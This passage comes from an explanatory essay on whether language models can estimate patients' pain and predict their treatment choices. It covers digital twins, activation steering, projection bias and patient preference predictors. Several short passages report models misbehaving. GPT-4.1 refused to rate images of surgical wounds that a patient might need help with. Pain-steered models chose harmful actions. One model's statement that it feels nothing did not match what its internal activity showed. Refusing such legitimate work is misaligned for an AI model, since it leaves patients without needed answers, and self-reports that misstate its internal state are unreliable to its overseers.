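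The evidence on whether images help is mixed. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4, which had learned from images as well as text, improved on GPT-3.5 most on the qualities most closely connected with vision. But Yang and colleagues compared four pairs of models and found that adding vision raised the score on the questions by only 2.3 percentage points on average. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o, which can also handle audio and video, was no closer to people overall than GPT-4. There is even less reason to expect images to help much with pain, because a photograph of a swollen knee shows the swelling but not how much it hurts.

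### Can training on people's ratings close the gap?

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave GPT-4o-mini extra training on human ratings of 2,358 English words. They tested it on 1,572 other words by measuring how far apart each pair of words was in the model's ratings and in people's, then correlating the two sets of distances. The extra training raised the correlation from 0.192 to 0.724.

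The improvement carried over between languages. A version trained on Dutch ratings reached 0.577 on the English words. Although it had seen only ratings for the senses, its correlation for movement also rose, from 0.105 to 0.345. This suggests that the model learned something partly general, and that a few thousand ratings can bring out much of what it had already learned. The ratings came from people with bodies, so this is better evidence that models can learn from human reports than that they can learn about the body from ordinary text.

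The gain depended heavily on the training format. When Wu and colleagues trained a version on questions and answers instead of ratings, its interoception ratings did not improve. If changing the format can remove the gain, training a model to rate the word "pain" may do little to help it estimate how much pain Ana is in. Wu and colleagues didn't test that, and larger models might transfer more of what they learn.

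### Estimating what people feel

Predicting how people will feel about something they see is a step closer to judging a person than rating words is. In a master's thesis, *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels*, Suominen (2026) compared GPT-4.1's predictions with 519 people's reactions to 354 short videos and 300 pictures. For the videos, people rated how strongly each one made them feel 48 emotions and related qualities. The model answered the same question ten times, and the researchers averaged its answers.

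The model saw only eight still frames from each video and, where people spoke, a transcript. Its predictions correlated with people's average ratings at 0.71 and 0.77 for the two sets of videos and 0.80 for the pictures. The correlation for "empathic pain" was especially high, at 0.88 in the larger set of videos. For a typical emotion, the predictions matched the average about as well as one group of five people matched another, and better than a single person matched everyone else. Some of the human ratings had never been published, so the model can't have memorised those.

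This result is impressive for the average viewer, but it is much weaker evidence about particular viewers, since people who watched the same video often felt differently. For the larger set of videos, the typical correlation between one person's ratings and everyone else's was only 0.43.

Ana's own words are the obvious place to look for how she differs from the average patient. Onysk and Huys (2025), in *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition*, asked 704 people eight open questions about symptoms of depression, such as low mood and tiredness. Participants had 90 seconds to write at least 30 words on each, then filled in standard questionnaires. The researchers gave the answers to several language models without extra training and asked the models to fill in the questionnaires as the writer would.

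The best model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, is small by current standards. Its estimates of people's total depression scores correlated with their own scores at 0.87. This is about as high as one could hope, since people who take the same questionnaire twice within 48 hours get scores that correlate at about 0.84. The correlation was slightly lower for another depression questionnaire (0.84) and lower still for anxiety (0.75), which the questions had not asked about. For single symptoms, the correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.78.

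These results are much better than the SemEval systems', probably because the questions asked directly about the symptoms the model had to score. Even small differences in wording seemed to matter, since the model did worse on two questions that began with a general request to share or describe something than on the other six, which had two parts. So Ana's assistant would probably learn more by asking "How bad is the pain, and what does it stop you doing?" than by reading whatever she happens to type.

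### Do models pull extreme states towards the middle?

Gemma scored people who reported no symptom about one point too high on a scale from 0 to 3. The error fell by 0.58 for each extra point that people reported, which implies that Gemma scored people at the top of the scale about 0.7 points too low, so a severe symptom would look moderate.

Onysk and Huys attribute part of the model's error to the participants. Some described a symptom in writing and then denied it on the questionnaire, or did the reverse, so an estimate based on the writing would not match the score. The scale also contributes, because 3 is the highest score and any error for somebody who scored 3 has to be an underestimate.

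But there is a more general reason, which applies to any estimator with incomplete information. Suppose it tries to keep its squared errors as small as possible, and its estimates correlate with the true scores at *r*. If the two are related in roughly a straight line, then for people with a given true score:

average estimate = overall average + *r*² × (true score − overall average)

In an invented example, the average pain score is 5 and the estimates have a correlation of 0.8 with patients' real pain, which would be very good. Patients whose pain is really 9 get an average estimate of 5 + 0.64 × (9 − 5), or about 7.6, and patients whose pain is really 1 get about 2.4. The estimator couldn't easily correct this, because the patients it rates at 7.6 do average 7.6. That group includes people in severe pain and people in moderate pain, and the estimator can't tell them apart.

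The formula fits the depression results quite well. Gemma's scores rose by about 0.42 for each point that people reported, and for correlations between 0.56 and 0.78 the formula gives a rise of between 0.31 and 0.61. The pull towards the middle is therefore about as large as it would be for a human reader with equally good information, so the model's lack of feelings isn't needed to explain it.

The same thing happened in the Chinese word study, which used no language model. The regression's predictions varied less than people's ratings. People rated "breakfast" 4.5 for taste, and the regression predicted 3.0. They rated "longing" 1.45 for vision, and it predicted 2.1. Chen and colleagues explain that when the word statistics contain little information about a quality, the regression's predictions stay near the average.

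Language models do not always err this way. GPT-4.1's estimates were too low for videos that people found mildly moving, often predicting no feeling at all, but accurate for videos that moved people strongly. Suominen thinks it may have missed subtle cues such as music and tone of voice. Its estimates for pictures were slightly too high. GPT-5's first estimates in the SemEval contest were too strong, and Lee and colleagues found that models mostly rated words higher than people did, except for diseases. A chatbot asked for a number doesn't necessarily give the one that minimises squared error, so it may exaggerate or flatten feelings depending on how the question is worded. Developers would have to measure the error for each model and each kind of question before correcting it.

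None of these studies had a model estimate patients' own pain scores, so they can't settle whether models underrate severe pain. "Empathic pain" is the feeling of watching someone else get hurt, which may be quite different from the pain of a bad knee. GPT-4.1 also refused to rate a few of the pictures, including some of pus-filled surgical wounds, and a patient who sends a photograph of an infected incision needs an answer.

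Newer models might do better, but few studies have checked. In the most recent comparison of how well models predict reactions to scenes, from January 2026, Grok 4.1 matched GPT-4.1 on pictures but did slightly worse on videos. The depression study used only small open models. More capable ones could pick up subtler signs in what people write, which would raise the correlation and weaken the pull. Some pull would remain, because models can't pick up what people leave out.

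It would be more useful for the assistant to report how uncertain its estimates are than for a developer to stretch them until they are as spread out as real scores. Stretching would help the patients in the worst pain, but it would also give high scores to many people in moderate pain, some of whom would then get opioids they didn't need. In the invented example, suppose true scores have a standard deviation of 2. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one in six of the patients estimated at 7.6 has a true score of 8.8 or higher. For a patient who can't give a score, that chance would be a reason for a nurse to check again soon.

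## Do simulated people choose as real people in an emotional state do?

Instead of estimating Ana's pain, her assistant could try to simulate her choice. It would give a language model everything it knows about Ana, add that she is in severe pain, and ask whether she would take another dose. Researchers call a model that answers for a particular person a digital twin. The method works only if a twin's choices change under pain or fear the way the person's would.

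### How researchers build a digital twin

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, surveyed 2,058 Americans for nearly two and a half hours each. The 500 questions covered their background, personality, reasoning skills and economic choices. The researchers held back each person's answers to a pricing study and 16 well-known experiments on biases in judgement. They put the remaining answers in a language model's prompt as a long text and asked the model to answer the held-back questions as that person would. Each "twin" is therefore an unmodified language model with a long description of one person in its prompt.

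The twins' answers were 72% accurate on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. Random answers scored 59%. People who answered the same questions again a few weeks later matched their earlier answers with 82% accuracy.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested the twins harder by inviting the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. On average, the twins' answers correlated with their human counterparts' at only 0.20. They were barely more accurate than answers from the same model with no information about the person (75% against 73%). The twins differed less from one another than the people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Most of the work used GPT-4.1, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall. So even before anyone told it about her pain, a twin of Ana would probably choose much as the model predicts a typical patient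 would.

### Two ways to put a twin in a state

The simpler way is to state in the prompt that the person is grateful or afraid, or to have the model write about an event that would cause the feeling before it answers any questions. Psychologists use the same kind of writing task to change people's moods.

The other way, activation steering, changes the model's internal activity while it runs. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. Researchers run the model on texts about one state and on comparison texts, average the numbers for each set, and subtract one average from the other. They scale the difference to a length of 1 and call the result a direction. They then add it to the model's activity at a chosen strength, β, for every word:

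steered activity = ordinary activity + β × direction

Suppose a layer of an invented model has only two numbers. They average (3, 5) for texts about lacking control and (0, 1) for texts about having control. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Steering at a strength of 2.5 adds 1.5 to the first number and 2 to the second. Real layers have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

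### Gratitude and lack of control

Peng and colleagues tested the writing method on 1,000 people and their digital twins. Each person wrote for two minutes about a time they felt grateful, their morning routine, an incident they could control, or one they could not. They then rated how they felt and answered questions less related to the writing task. Their twins did the same. In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, Fan (2026) later repeated the experiment with descriptions of 100 of these people and a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

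The table shows how far the emotional topic moved the average answer on a seven-point scale, compared with the routine or in-control topic.

| Measure | People | Twins (Peng and colleagues) | Twins (Fan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.81 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| Feeling uplifted | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Concern for people hurt by tariffs | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Lack of control | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
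| Mental fatigue | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Wish for predictability | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

The writing changed how both people and twins rated themselves, but the twins usually reacted more. The gap is even wider in standard deviations, because the twins' answers vary less than people's. Writing about an uncontrollable incident shifted the rated sense of control by about 0.25 standard deviations in people and about 1.1 in the GPT-4.1 twins.

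The wish for predictability is the closest measure to what an assistant has to estimate, because it is a preference and not a feeling. It changed by 0.25 points in people and by only 0.05 in the GPT-4.1 twins. So although the twins exaggerated the feeling, they understated its effect on what people wanted. This is one small effect, and the twins' concern for others changed while people's did not. Still, no single correction would fix both errors, because dividing every reaction by three to get the sense of control right would make the predictability error worse.

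The twins may over-react partly because they have learned the usual results of such experiments, since the writing tasks come from published studies. Peng and colleagues report that twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic experiment but not in a new one. The twins may also over-react because they have only their prompt and the essay they have just written, whereas a person's sense of control comes from years of experience, which two minutes of writing hardly changes.

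Fan also tried replacing the writing task with steering, using directions taken from the essays that people had written in the original experiment. The aim was to match the prompted version of the same model, not people. Gratitude ratings matched at a strength of about 2.7, but ratings of feeling uplifted matched at 1.8 and were already far too high at 2.5 (4.5 against 3.7), so no one strength matched both. For lack of control, even the weakest steering overshot on both the sense of control and fatigue. At the strongest setting, more than a fifth of the answers were unusable.

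The steering direction may be part of the problem, because it may push the model towards the topic of gratitude as much as towards the feeling. Essays about gratitude differ from essays about brushing one's teeth in subject as well as in feeling, and a simple classifier that used only the words could tell them apart perfectly. Even if a developer steered Ana's twin until its pain score matched hers, the twin's choice about morphine could still be wrong.

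### When nobody mentions the emotion

In most real decisions nobody names the emotion, and digital twins then tend to make the opposite mistake. Toubia and colleagues asked people about a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, both the first time and when asked again a few weeks later. Only 4% of the twins refused.

Zhang and Ma (2026) asked twins built on other models the same question in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*. Refusals ranged from 0.2% for Qwen 2.5 Max and Gemma 4 to 9.4% for DeepSeek V3.1. They also checked 15 effects that the human participants had shown in other tests. Depending on the model, the twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16. In one task, only 30% of people used the strategy that wins most often, but every model did.

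Zhang and Ma treat the vaccine refusals as omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing over a smaller harm from acting. Dread of a possibly deadly injection could cause this bias, but neither team measured fear. People may also distrust vaccines, and Toubia and colleagues suspect that the twins trust doctors more than people do. The twins are therefore missing something that strongly affects people's choices, but it may not be fear.

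Peng and colleagues found a similar gap in a study of news headlines. Prompting people to think about accuracy did not reliably make them more likely to share true entertainment stories rather than false ones, but it did for their simulated twins. The researchers suggest that the fun of sharing outweighs accuracy for people, and that the twins do not feel that fun.

Language models could over-react to stated emotions and miss unstated ones for the same reason, which is that they produce text that fits the prompt. After an essay about helplessness, a low rating fits the statement "I feel in control of my life." The vaccine question contains two percentages and no emotion, so comparing the numbers fits. Real people are also influenced by things the prompt leaves out, such as their own dread when they answer the vaccine question or their settled lives when they rate their control after the essay.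 Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, but it would be easy to add a sentence about dread to the vaccine question and see whether the twins' refusals rise above 45%.

If the explanation is right, the answer Ana's assistant gets from her simulated twin would depend on what the prompt emphasised. The twin might ask for morphine if the prompt stressed her pain, regardless of what Ana had said about dependence, and might repeat the refusal Ana gave when calm if the prompt left the pain out.

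### The experiment that is missing

A limited literature search found no study that compared simulated people with real people who were in pain, craving, hungry or afraid. Gratitude and a remembered loss of control are milder states, so the results above may not apply to these stronger ones.

Read and Loewenstein's ice-water experiment suggests a way to fill the gap. Researchers would survey each volunteer while calm, including questions about past pain and painkillers, and build a simulated twin from the answers. Each volunteer would then accept or refuse payments for further pain on one day while calm and on another while in pain, in random order. As in the original, the researchers would hold each volunteer to their answer on one offer drawn at random. They could use heat instead of ice water, and new payment amounts, so that a model could not repeat published results.

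The twins would answer the same offers under several conditions. One version would get no mention of pain, another a written description of it, and another steering. A fourth would get the volunteer's own words and pain rating from the moment. The researchers could then compare how far pain moved the average choice in each group:

response ratio = change in the twins' choices ÷ change in people's choices

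A ratio of 1 would mean that pain affected the twins as much as it affected people. For Peng and colleagues' twins, the same ratio is about 3.2 for the sense of control (1.00 ÷ 0.31) and 0.2 for the wish for predictability (0.05 ÷ 0.25).

Researchers should choose the wording and steering strength using half of the volunteers and test both on the other half. They should also test a different choice, such as whether to take a painkiller that causes drowsiness, because Fan's results show that a match on one measure may not hold on another. They should compare each twin with its own volunteer, because the twins could get the average right and still be wrong about who changes their mind. The most useful benchmark would be the average choice of other volunteers in pain. If the twins did not predict better than that average, an assistant would do better to use the average.

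### Do the models feel anything themselves?

Steering a twin would mean something different if the steered model were really in pain, or in a state that worked like pain. Most people who build twins assume the model is in neither state, but several recent studies are relevant to this question.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Keeling and colleagues in which several models gave up points to avoid a pain that existed only as a rule in the prompt. They did so more as the stated intensity of the pain rose. This is weak evidence of feeling, because the models were trained on human writing, which includes many accounts of people avoiding pain.

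In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked inside 25 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, for a direction in their internal activity specific to pain. They compared sentences about five kinds of pain, from physical injury to humiliation, with sentences about other things, such as fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations. The direction they found separated pain from the rest in every model. Sentences about an injury that did not hurt scored lower than sentences about pain, but higher than the other comparisons. When the researchers steered models along this direction, the models wrote about worthlessness and failure, and some chose harmful actions that they almost never chose otherwise. The researchers think these choices reflect a breakdown in avoiding harm more than an attempt to escape pain.

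In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) tested whether models can report this state by steering three of them during neutral tasks, then asking whether anything had changed. The largest, Qwen2.5-32B, never named pain in 2,880 trials. Yet a simple classifier could tell pain from sadness in the models' internal activity with at least 98% accuracy, and the two smaller models learned to report the state after extra training. A model's statement that it feels nothing is therefore poor evidence about what is happening inside it.

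Berg and Kaiser studied models' choices instead of their self-reports. They had models write passages about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". When the models processed the passages again, the researchers steered them towards pleasant or unpleasant activity, but only during the passages about one zone. They then turned steering off and asked which zone the model would continue in. Although the text was identical in every condition, five of the seven models leaned towards a zone processed under pleasant steering and away from one processed under unpleasant steering.

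One of the models, OLMo-2-32B, showed almost none of this effect until its developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. When the same model had a tool to remove steering, it used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong unpleasant steering, compared with about 7% under steering in random directions. It sought out pleasant steering no more often than it used the tool when unsteered.

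Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reviews three other studies from that year and doubts that they establish functional valence, meaning states that work like feeling good or bad whether or not anything is felt. Williams accepts that models have internal states that are positive or negative, vary in degree and respond sensibly to events. But a belief about someone's feelings has those properties too, and an actor can keep track of a character's pain without being in pain.

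Pleasant and unpleasant states in people and animals also drive efforts to prolong or end the state itself, and they bias attention, memory and judgement. None of the three studies tested whether models show these biases or try to change their own state. Berg and Kaiser's result with the removal tool, published a month after the review, is some evidence of such attempts, though from one model.

Williams also found no conclusive evidence that models lack such states, and considers the question wide open. Berg and Kaiser point out that training may simply have linked positive activity with preferred answers. They add that reinforcement explains animal behaviour in much the same way, and people do not take this as proof that animals are indifferent to their states. A sceptic can reply that animals share much of our biology, while models learned from the writing of people who have feelings, so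 we would expect models to represent pain whether or not they felt it. Berg and Kaiser agree that behaviour cannot settle whether a model experiences anything. It is reasonable to assume for now that models feel nothing, but nobody has shown it.

### Would a pain-like state help a model predict people?

Even if a model had a state that worked like pain, that state would help Ana's assistant only if it rose and fell with her pain and changed the simulated choices the way pain changes hers.

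Some evidence suggests that models' internal states can change with a user's situation. Williams describes work by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, who varied how much Tylenol a user reported taking for back pain. As the dose went from safe to dangerous, the emotion-related activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted, although the message named no emotion. The model used largely the same activity to represent its own apparent emotions and other people's. But Tagliabue and colleagues found that their pain direction responded to harm aimed at the model and not to a user's suffering. Ferrara's measurements support this finding in some early and middle layers but contradict it in the late ones.

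The effects on choice look much less like human pain. In Ferrara's experiments, steering along the pain direction produced words such as "guilty" and "stupid", and none of the 160 completions, under any kind of steering, contained a word for physical pain. Someone with a bad knee mostly wants relief and rest. Williams notes that pain can also capture people's attention, make immediate relief outweigh later rewards and increase risk-taking. A useful simulation of a person in pain would need to reproduce those changes, but the three studies in the review did not look for them.

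A pain-like state could also make predictions worse. Berg and Kaiser added two characters to their experiment, Maya, who visited the zones, and Sam, who had visited neither. Steering the passages about one zone shifted the models' predictions of Sam's choices at least as much as it shifted their own choices, although Sam had no basis for a preference. Thirsty gym-goers similarly expected lost hikers to be thirsty, but their guess was more reasonable because hikers without water probably are. An assistant with a pain-like state might attribute it to Ana, a mistake that an assistant without feelings was supposed to avoid. However, the researchers created these states artificially, and nobody has shown that similar ones bias predictions about real patients in ordinary use.

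Developers would also need records of people's choices in pain to check whether a stand-in chooses the same way. A model without any such state could learn directly from those records. A stand-in might still be useful for rare states with few records, but developers would then have too few records to check it.

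## What is lost when preferences are modelled only from calm people's answers?

Developers who want to predict patients' choices can easily get calm people's answers from surveys and advance directives, but hardly anyone records what patients would give up for relief while they are suffering. A model trained only on calm answers would learn calm people's mistakes about what they would want when suffering. How much that matters depends partly on whether the mistakes follow a pattern that developers could correct.

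### A formula for projection bias

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually foresee the direction in which their wants will change but underestimate how far. A hungry diner knows that the meal will take the edge off and still orders too much. The formula puts a person's prediction somewhere between what they will want and what they want now:

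ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

Here c is what the person gets, such as a dose of morphine, s is the state they will be in when they get it, and s′ is the state they are in while predicting. The actual value of c to them will be u(c, s), and its value in their present state would be u(c, s′). The term on the left, ũ(c, s | s′), is the value they predict. The strength of the bias is α, a number from 0 to 1. At 0 the prediction is correct, and at 1 they expect to want exactly what they want now.

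Some invented numbers show what this does to Ana. Suppose the value of a dose, after allowing for its side effects, is the most she would pay for it. If the value is negative, it is the least that someone would have to pay her to take it. Before the operation she has no pain to relieve, so a dose would bring only drowsiness and worry about dependence, and its value is −$60. On the second night her pain is 8 out of 10 and the value is $20. If α is 0.4, her forecast before the operation is:

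0.6 × $20 + 0.4 × (−$60) = $12 − $24 = −$12

She therefore refuses opioids, even though she has taken into account that pain will make them more attractive. With these values, she would refuse at any α above 0.25.

A model trained on what a dose is worth to Ana today would learn −$60. One trained on her forecast would learn −$12, which is closer to the truth but still predicts the wrong choice. Only a model trained on her choices in pain would learn $20. The first two models might be hard to tell apart, because a signed directive records her refusal but not how close she was to changing her mind.

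People in pain make the same kind of mistake about what they will want when calm. If someone asked Ana on the second night what a dose would be worth to her next month, when her knee no longer hurts, the formula gives 0.6 × (−$60) + 0.4 × $20 = −$28, instead of −$60. She would expect not to want the dose, but would underestimate how much she would want to avoid it. So answers given in pain are a poor guide to long-term plans, such as whether to keep a supply of opioids at home.

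Nobody seems to have measured α for pain after surgery, but an experiment on snacks gives a rough idea of its size for hunger. In results reproduced by Loewenstein and colleagues, office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Among workers who were hungry and expected to be hungry again, 78% chose an unhealthy snack, compared with 56% of those who were full but expected to be hungry and 26% of those who were full and expected to be full. If the formula applied directly to these percentages, α would be (78 − 56) ÷ (78 − 26), or about 0.42. The results for workers who were hungry but expected to be full give about 0.31. Both estimates are rough because the percentages measure how many people chose an unhealthy snack, not how much they valued it.

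The formula also has a limit, acknowledged in the paper that introduced it. It uses a single α for every state, which implies that someone who has never been addicted to cocaine can predict craving as accurately as they predict thirst. An α measured on snacks may be far too low for severe pain.

### Two patients who look the same when calm

If a developer knew Ana's α, they could correct her forecast by subtracting α times the present value and dividing by 1 − α, which gives (−$12 + $24) ÷ 0.6 = $20. But people differ in α, and the only way to learn Ana's is to compare her forecast with what she wanted once she was in pain.

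To see why more questions beforehand would not help, suppose the value of a dose depends on pain in a simple way:

value = baseline + sensitivity × pain

The baseline is what a dose is worth to someone with no pain. Sensitivity is how much that value rises with each point on the pain scale. Ana has a baseline of −$60 and a sensitivity of $10, so when her pain is 8, a dose is worth −$60 + $10 × 8 = $20 to her.

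Ben, another invented patient, has the same baseline but a sensitivity of only $6. He has no projection bias (α = 0), so he forecasts correctly.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a dose when calm | −$60 | −$60 |
| Calm forecast for a pain of 8 | −$12 | −$12 |
| Real value at a pain of 4 | −$20 | −$36 |
| Real value at a pain of 8 | $20 | −$12 |

Before surgery, two patients, Ana and Ben, name the same price for a dose of morphine today, make the same forecast of what they will want afterwards, and sign the same form. On the second night after surgery, Ana wants morphine and Ben still does not. A model built only from their answers before surgery would miss this difference.

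Asking Ana and Ben to forecast their preferences at other levels of pain would not distinguish them either. Together, the two equations imply that a calm forecast equals the baseline plus (1 − α) × sensitivity × pain. Since (1 − α) × sensitivity is $6 for both Ana (0.6 × $10) and Ben (1 × $6), their forecasts match at every level of pain. We can learn the baseline from a calm person's present choices, but their forecasts add only the product (1 − α) × sensitivity, which could come from high sensitivity and a strong bias or from low sensitivity and no bias.

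Other patients' reports and choices in pain supply part of the missing information. Suppose earlier patients had an average sensitivity of $9. A model that combined this with the baseline would predict −$60 + $9 × 8 = $12 for both Ana and Ben. The prediction would be right that Ana wants a dose and wrong that Ben does. If most patients are more like Ana, this is a large improvement on relying on the forms alone, but the model cannot identify the exceptions.

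Only Ana's and Ben's own answers in pain can show how much pain changes what each of them wants. On the first evening, both have a pain of 4 and both refuse a dose, but Ana would take one if paid $20 and Ben only if paid $36. A yes-or-no question would miss this difference. Ana's price has fallen $40 from the baseline over 4 points of pain, a sensitivity of $10 per point, and Ben's has fallen $24, a sensitivity of $6 per point. The model can now predict correctly that they will choose differently the next night.

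Real answers are less exact. If the price Ana named on the first evening was $10 off, the estimate of her sensitivity would be off by $2.50 and the prediction for the second night by $20, which could cancel the whole value of the dose. A sensible model would start near the average for other patients and move towards Ana's own figure as she gave more answers, like the personal models of alcohol lapses.

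The straight line is also a simplification. Loewenstein argues that people in extreme states will give up almost anything for relief, so the value of a dose may climb much faster between 7 and 9 than between 2 and 4. A straight line drawn from Ana's answers at 4 would then understate what she wants at 8. Answers from patients who have already been at 8 could show the shape of the curve, and Ana's own answers could show whether she values a dose more or less than they do.

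If Ana once broke her wrist, the hospital's record of the painkiller doses she asked for and turned down may be better evidence of how sensitive she is to pain than anything on the form she signed last week.

### What descriptions add, and where they mislead

Written descriptions mainly help a model estimate the pain. If most accounts of an operation describe the second night as the worst, the model can predict roughly when a patient's pain will peak and how high it will reach on a pain scale.

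Descriptions can also correct calm people's answers. Swiss researchers asked 1,469 people aged 58 and over whether they would want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped, and how likely a 70-year-old is to leave hospital alive after receiving CPR outside hospital. According to *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, only 9.3% knew that the chance is 25% or less. Those who knew were about 18 percentage points more likely than the rest not to want resuscitation. The survey doesn't show that telling people the odds would change their minds, since people who know the odds may differ in other ways. Still, people can learn the odds without having a cardiac arrest, and knowing them probably brings their answers closer to an informed preference.

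But we can learn little about sensitivity from a description. Ana and Ben could both write that the pain was "burning, and worse at night" even if their sensitivity differed. In the ice-water experiment, the description conveyed how much the water hurt but not how the pain would affect people's choices.

Descriptions of long illnesses can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a state seem worse than it is to the people in it. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which healthy people predicted that life on dialysis would rate 0.39 on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), while dialysis patients rated it 0.56. Another study spent a year following people who were waiting for a kidney transplant. Those who did not get one had underestimated the quality of life they later reported, and those who did had overestimated it.

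The formula covers these errors too, if the state includes how used to dialysis someone is. Healthy people know that they would adapt, but they underestimate how much. More precise scales widened the gap between their answers and patients' answers, which counts against the suggestion that the two groups just use the scale differently. Getting people to think carefully about adaptation could narrow the gap, so a description that covers how patients spend their week as well as the effects of dialysis might work better than a purely medical one.

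A model trained on calm people's reactions to descriptions could underestimate how much Ana will want morphine on her second night and overestimate how much she would mind years of dialysis.

### Tools that predict a patient's choices

These errors matter most for patients who can no longer answer. When a patient loses the capacity to decide, doctors usually ask a relative or another surrogate to choose as the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review of 16 studies, found that surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had picked them or when they had discussed the patient's wishes together.

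*The economics of decision-making in dementia care and related life-limiting illness* (Maksimovic, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a US experiment in which people choosing for somebody else were more likely to follow their own preferences when the patient's were unclear. The decision then depends on two forecasts made while calm, the patient's own and the surrogate's.

The bioethicists Rid and Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use a survey of large numbers of people about the treatments they would want in various situations to estimate a patient's choice from age and other characteristics. A later version, the personalised patient preference predictor or P4, would instead further train a language model on the individual patient's own material, such as emails, medical records and questionnaires. Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) note in *Patient preference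 predictors revisited* that no hospital or clinic had adopted any version 18 years after the original proposal.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes one prototype, built from the answers of 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing. It predicted whether people would want to be resuscitated with up to 70.6% accuracy. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) note that two of the prototype's developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticised the P4.

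That figure may be only about five points higher than the accuracy of predicting "yes" for everybody, since 65.2% of people in the Swiss survey of resuscitation wishes said yes. The comparison is rough because the two samples are not the same.

Language models have reached similar scores. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng tested GPT-4 on a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between hypothetical treatments. It predicted 70.5% of choices correctly. In a separate test, its accuracy rose from 53% with 5 sample questions to 64% with 10, then levelled off. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues say it remains unclear whether such models can predict how individuals differ, which is the purpose of a personalised tool.

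Two newer systems have higher reported figures. P4-DT, from August 2026, reached 81.7% in a test with 12 pairs of patients and surrogates. If the pairs contributed equally, each accounted for about 8 percentage points, so a few unusual patients could have changed the result a lot. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a National University of Singapore project page, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. That system learns from people's answers to scenarios and tracks how their priorities shift between contexts, which goes further than a list of fixed wishes. But people's answers to a scenario can shift only as far as they can imagine being in it.

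### Which answers were the predictors scored against?

An accuracy score shows how often a prediction matches some answer, so it matters who gave that answer and in what state. In the 16 studies of surrogates, which used 151 hypothetical scenarios, patients said what they would want in an imagined illness, their surrogates guessed, and the researchers counted the matches. The surrogates' 68% score is therefore how often they correctly predicted what patients expected to want.

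According to *I Wish I Knew*, the questionnaire for the Swiss model asked whether people would want to be resuscitated if their heart or breathing stopped "in their current health state", so they did not have to imagine years of illness. But people who survive a cardiac arrest may not return to their previous health, and their answers do not show what they would want then. Few people who answered similar questions knew the odds of surviving, so these preferences may not have been informed either.

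P4-DT's 81.7% and the 86.7% would be evidence about what people want in illness only if the patients were in the state the questions were about.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* argues that an AI might be able to predict a patient's preferences about future health conditions, but not the preferences of the person that patient will become. Citing an earlier review, it says that about 30% of patients change their preferences in unpredictable ways.

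A small calculation shows what this could do to a score. Suppose a predictor matches people's advance answers to a yes-or-no question with accuracy a, and a share c of them would answer differently once ill. If the changes have nothing to do with which patients the predictor gets wrong, then:

accuracy once ill = a × (1 − c) + (1 − a) × c

The second part counts patients whose advance answers the predictor got wrong but who later changed their minds to the answer it had predicted. With c at 0.3, surrogates' accuracy would fall from 68% to about 57%, the Swiss model's from 70.6% to 58%, and P4-DT's from 81.7% to 63%. Even a perfect predictor of advance answers would score only 70%. P4-DT's lead over surrogates would shrink from nearly 14 points to between 5 and 6.

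The calculation is too pessimistic if the changes are partly predictable. If illness changed most people's preferences in the same way, a model trained on ill patients' answers could predict the shift and do better than 70%. Developers who trained a model on advance answers would not notice that it missed the shift, because they would also test it on advance answers.

### How much do ill people's answers change?

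The 30% is only one estimate. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of 5,711 patients who answered questions about their care at least twice. In 10 of the studies, more than half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. The review suggests projection bias as a partial explanation.

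Some of this instability comes from how changes were counted. A patient who changed once in seven interviews counts as unstable, and Murali and colleagues used the highest figure whenever a study gave several. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional interview. People who answer slightly at random would produce the same pattern, so the review shows that asking once or even twice misses many changes, but not that half of seriously ill patients really come to want something else. Murali and colleagues also mention a study in which terminally ill patients reported their will to live every 12 hours, and it rose and fell with their health and emotions.

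Patients' preferences changed in different directions. In one study, patients who felt hopeless tended to shift towards preferring quality of life over a longer life. In another, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to change their preference to dying at home. Patients who misunderstood their prognosis shifted towards aggressive treatment in one study. A developer could not capture these changes with one α and one kind of state, and misunderstanding a prognosis is not a felt state.

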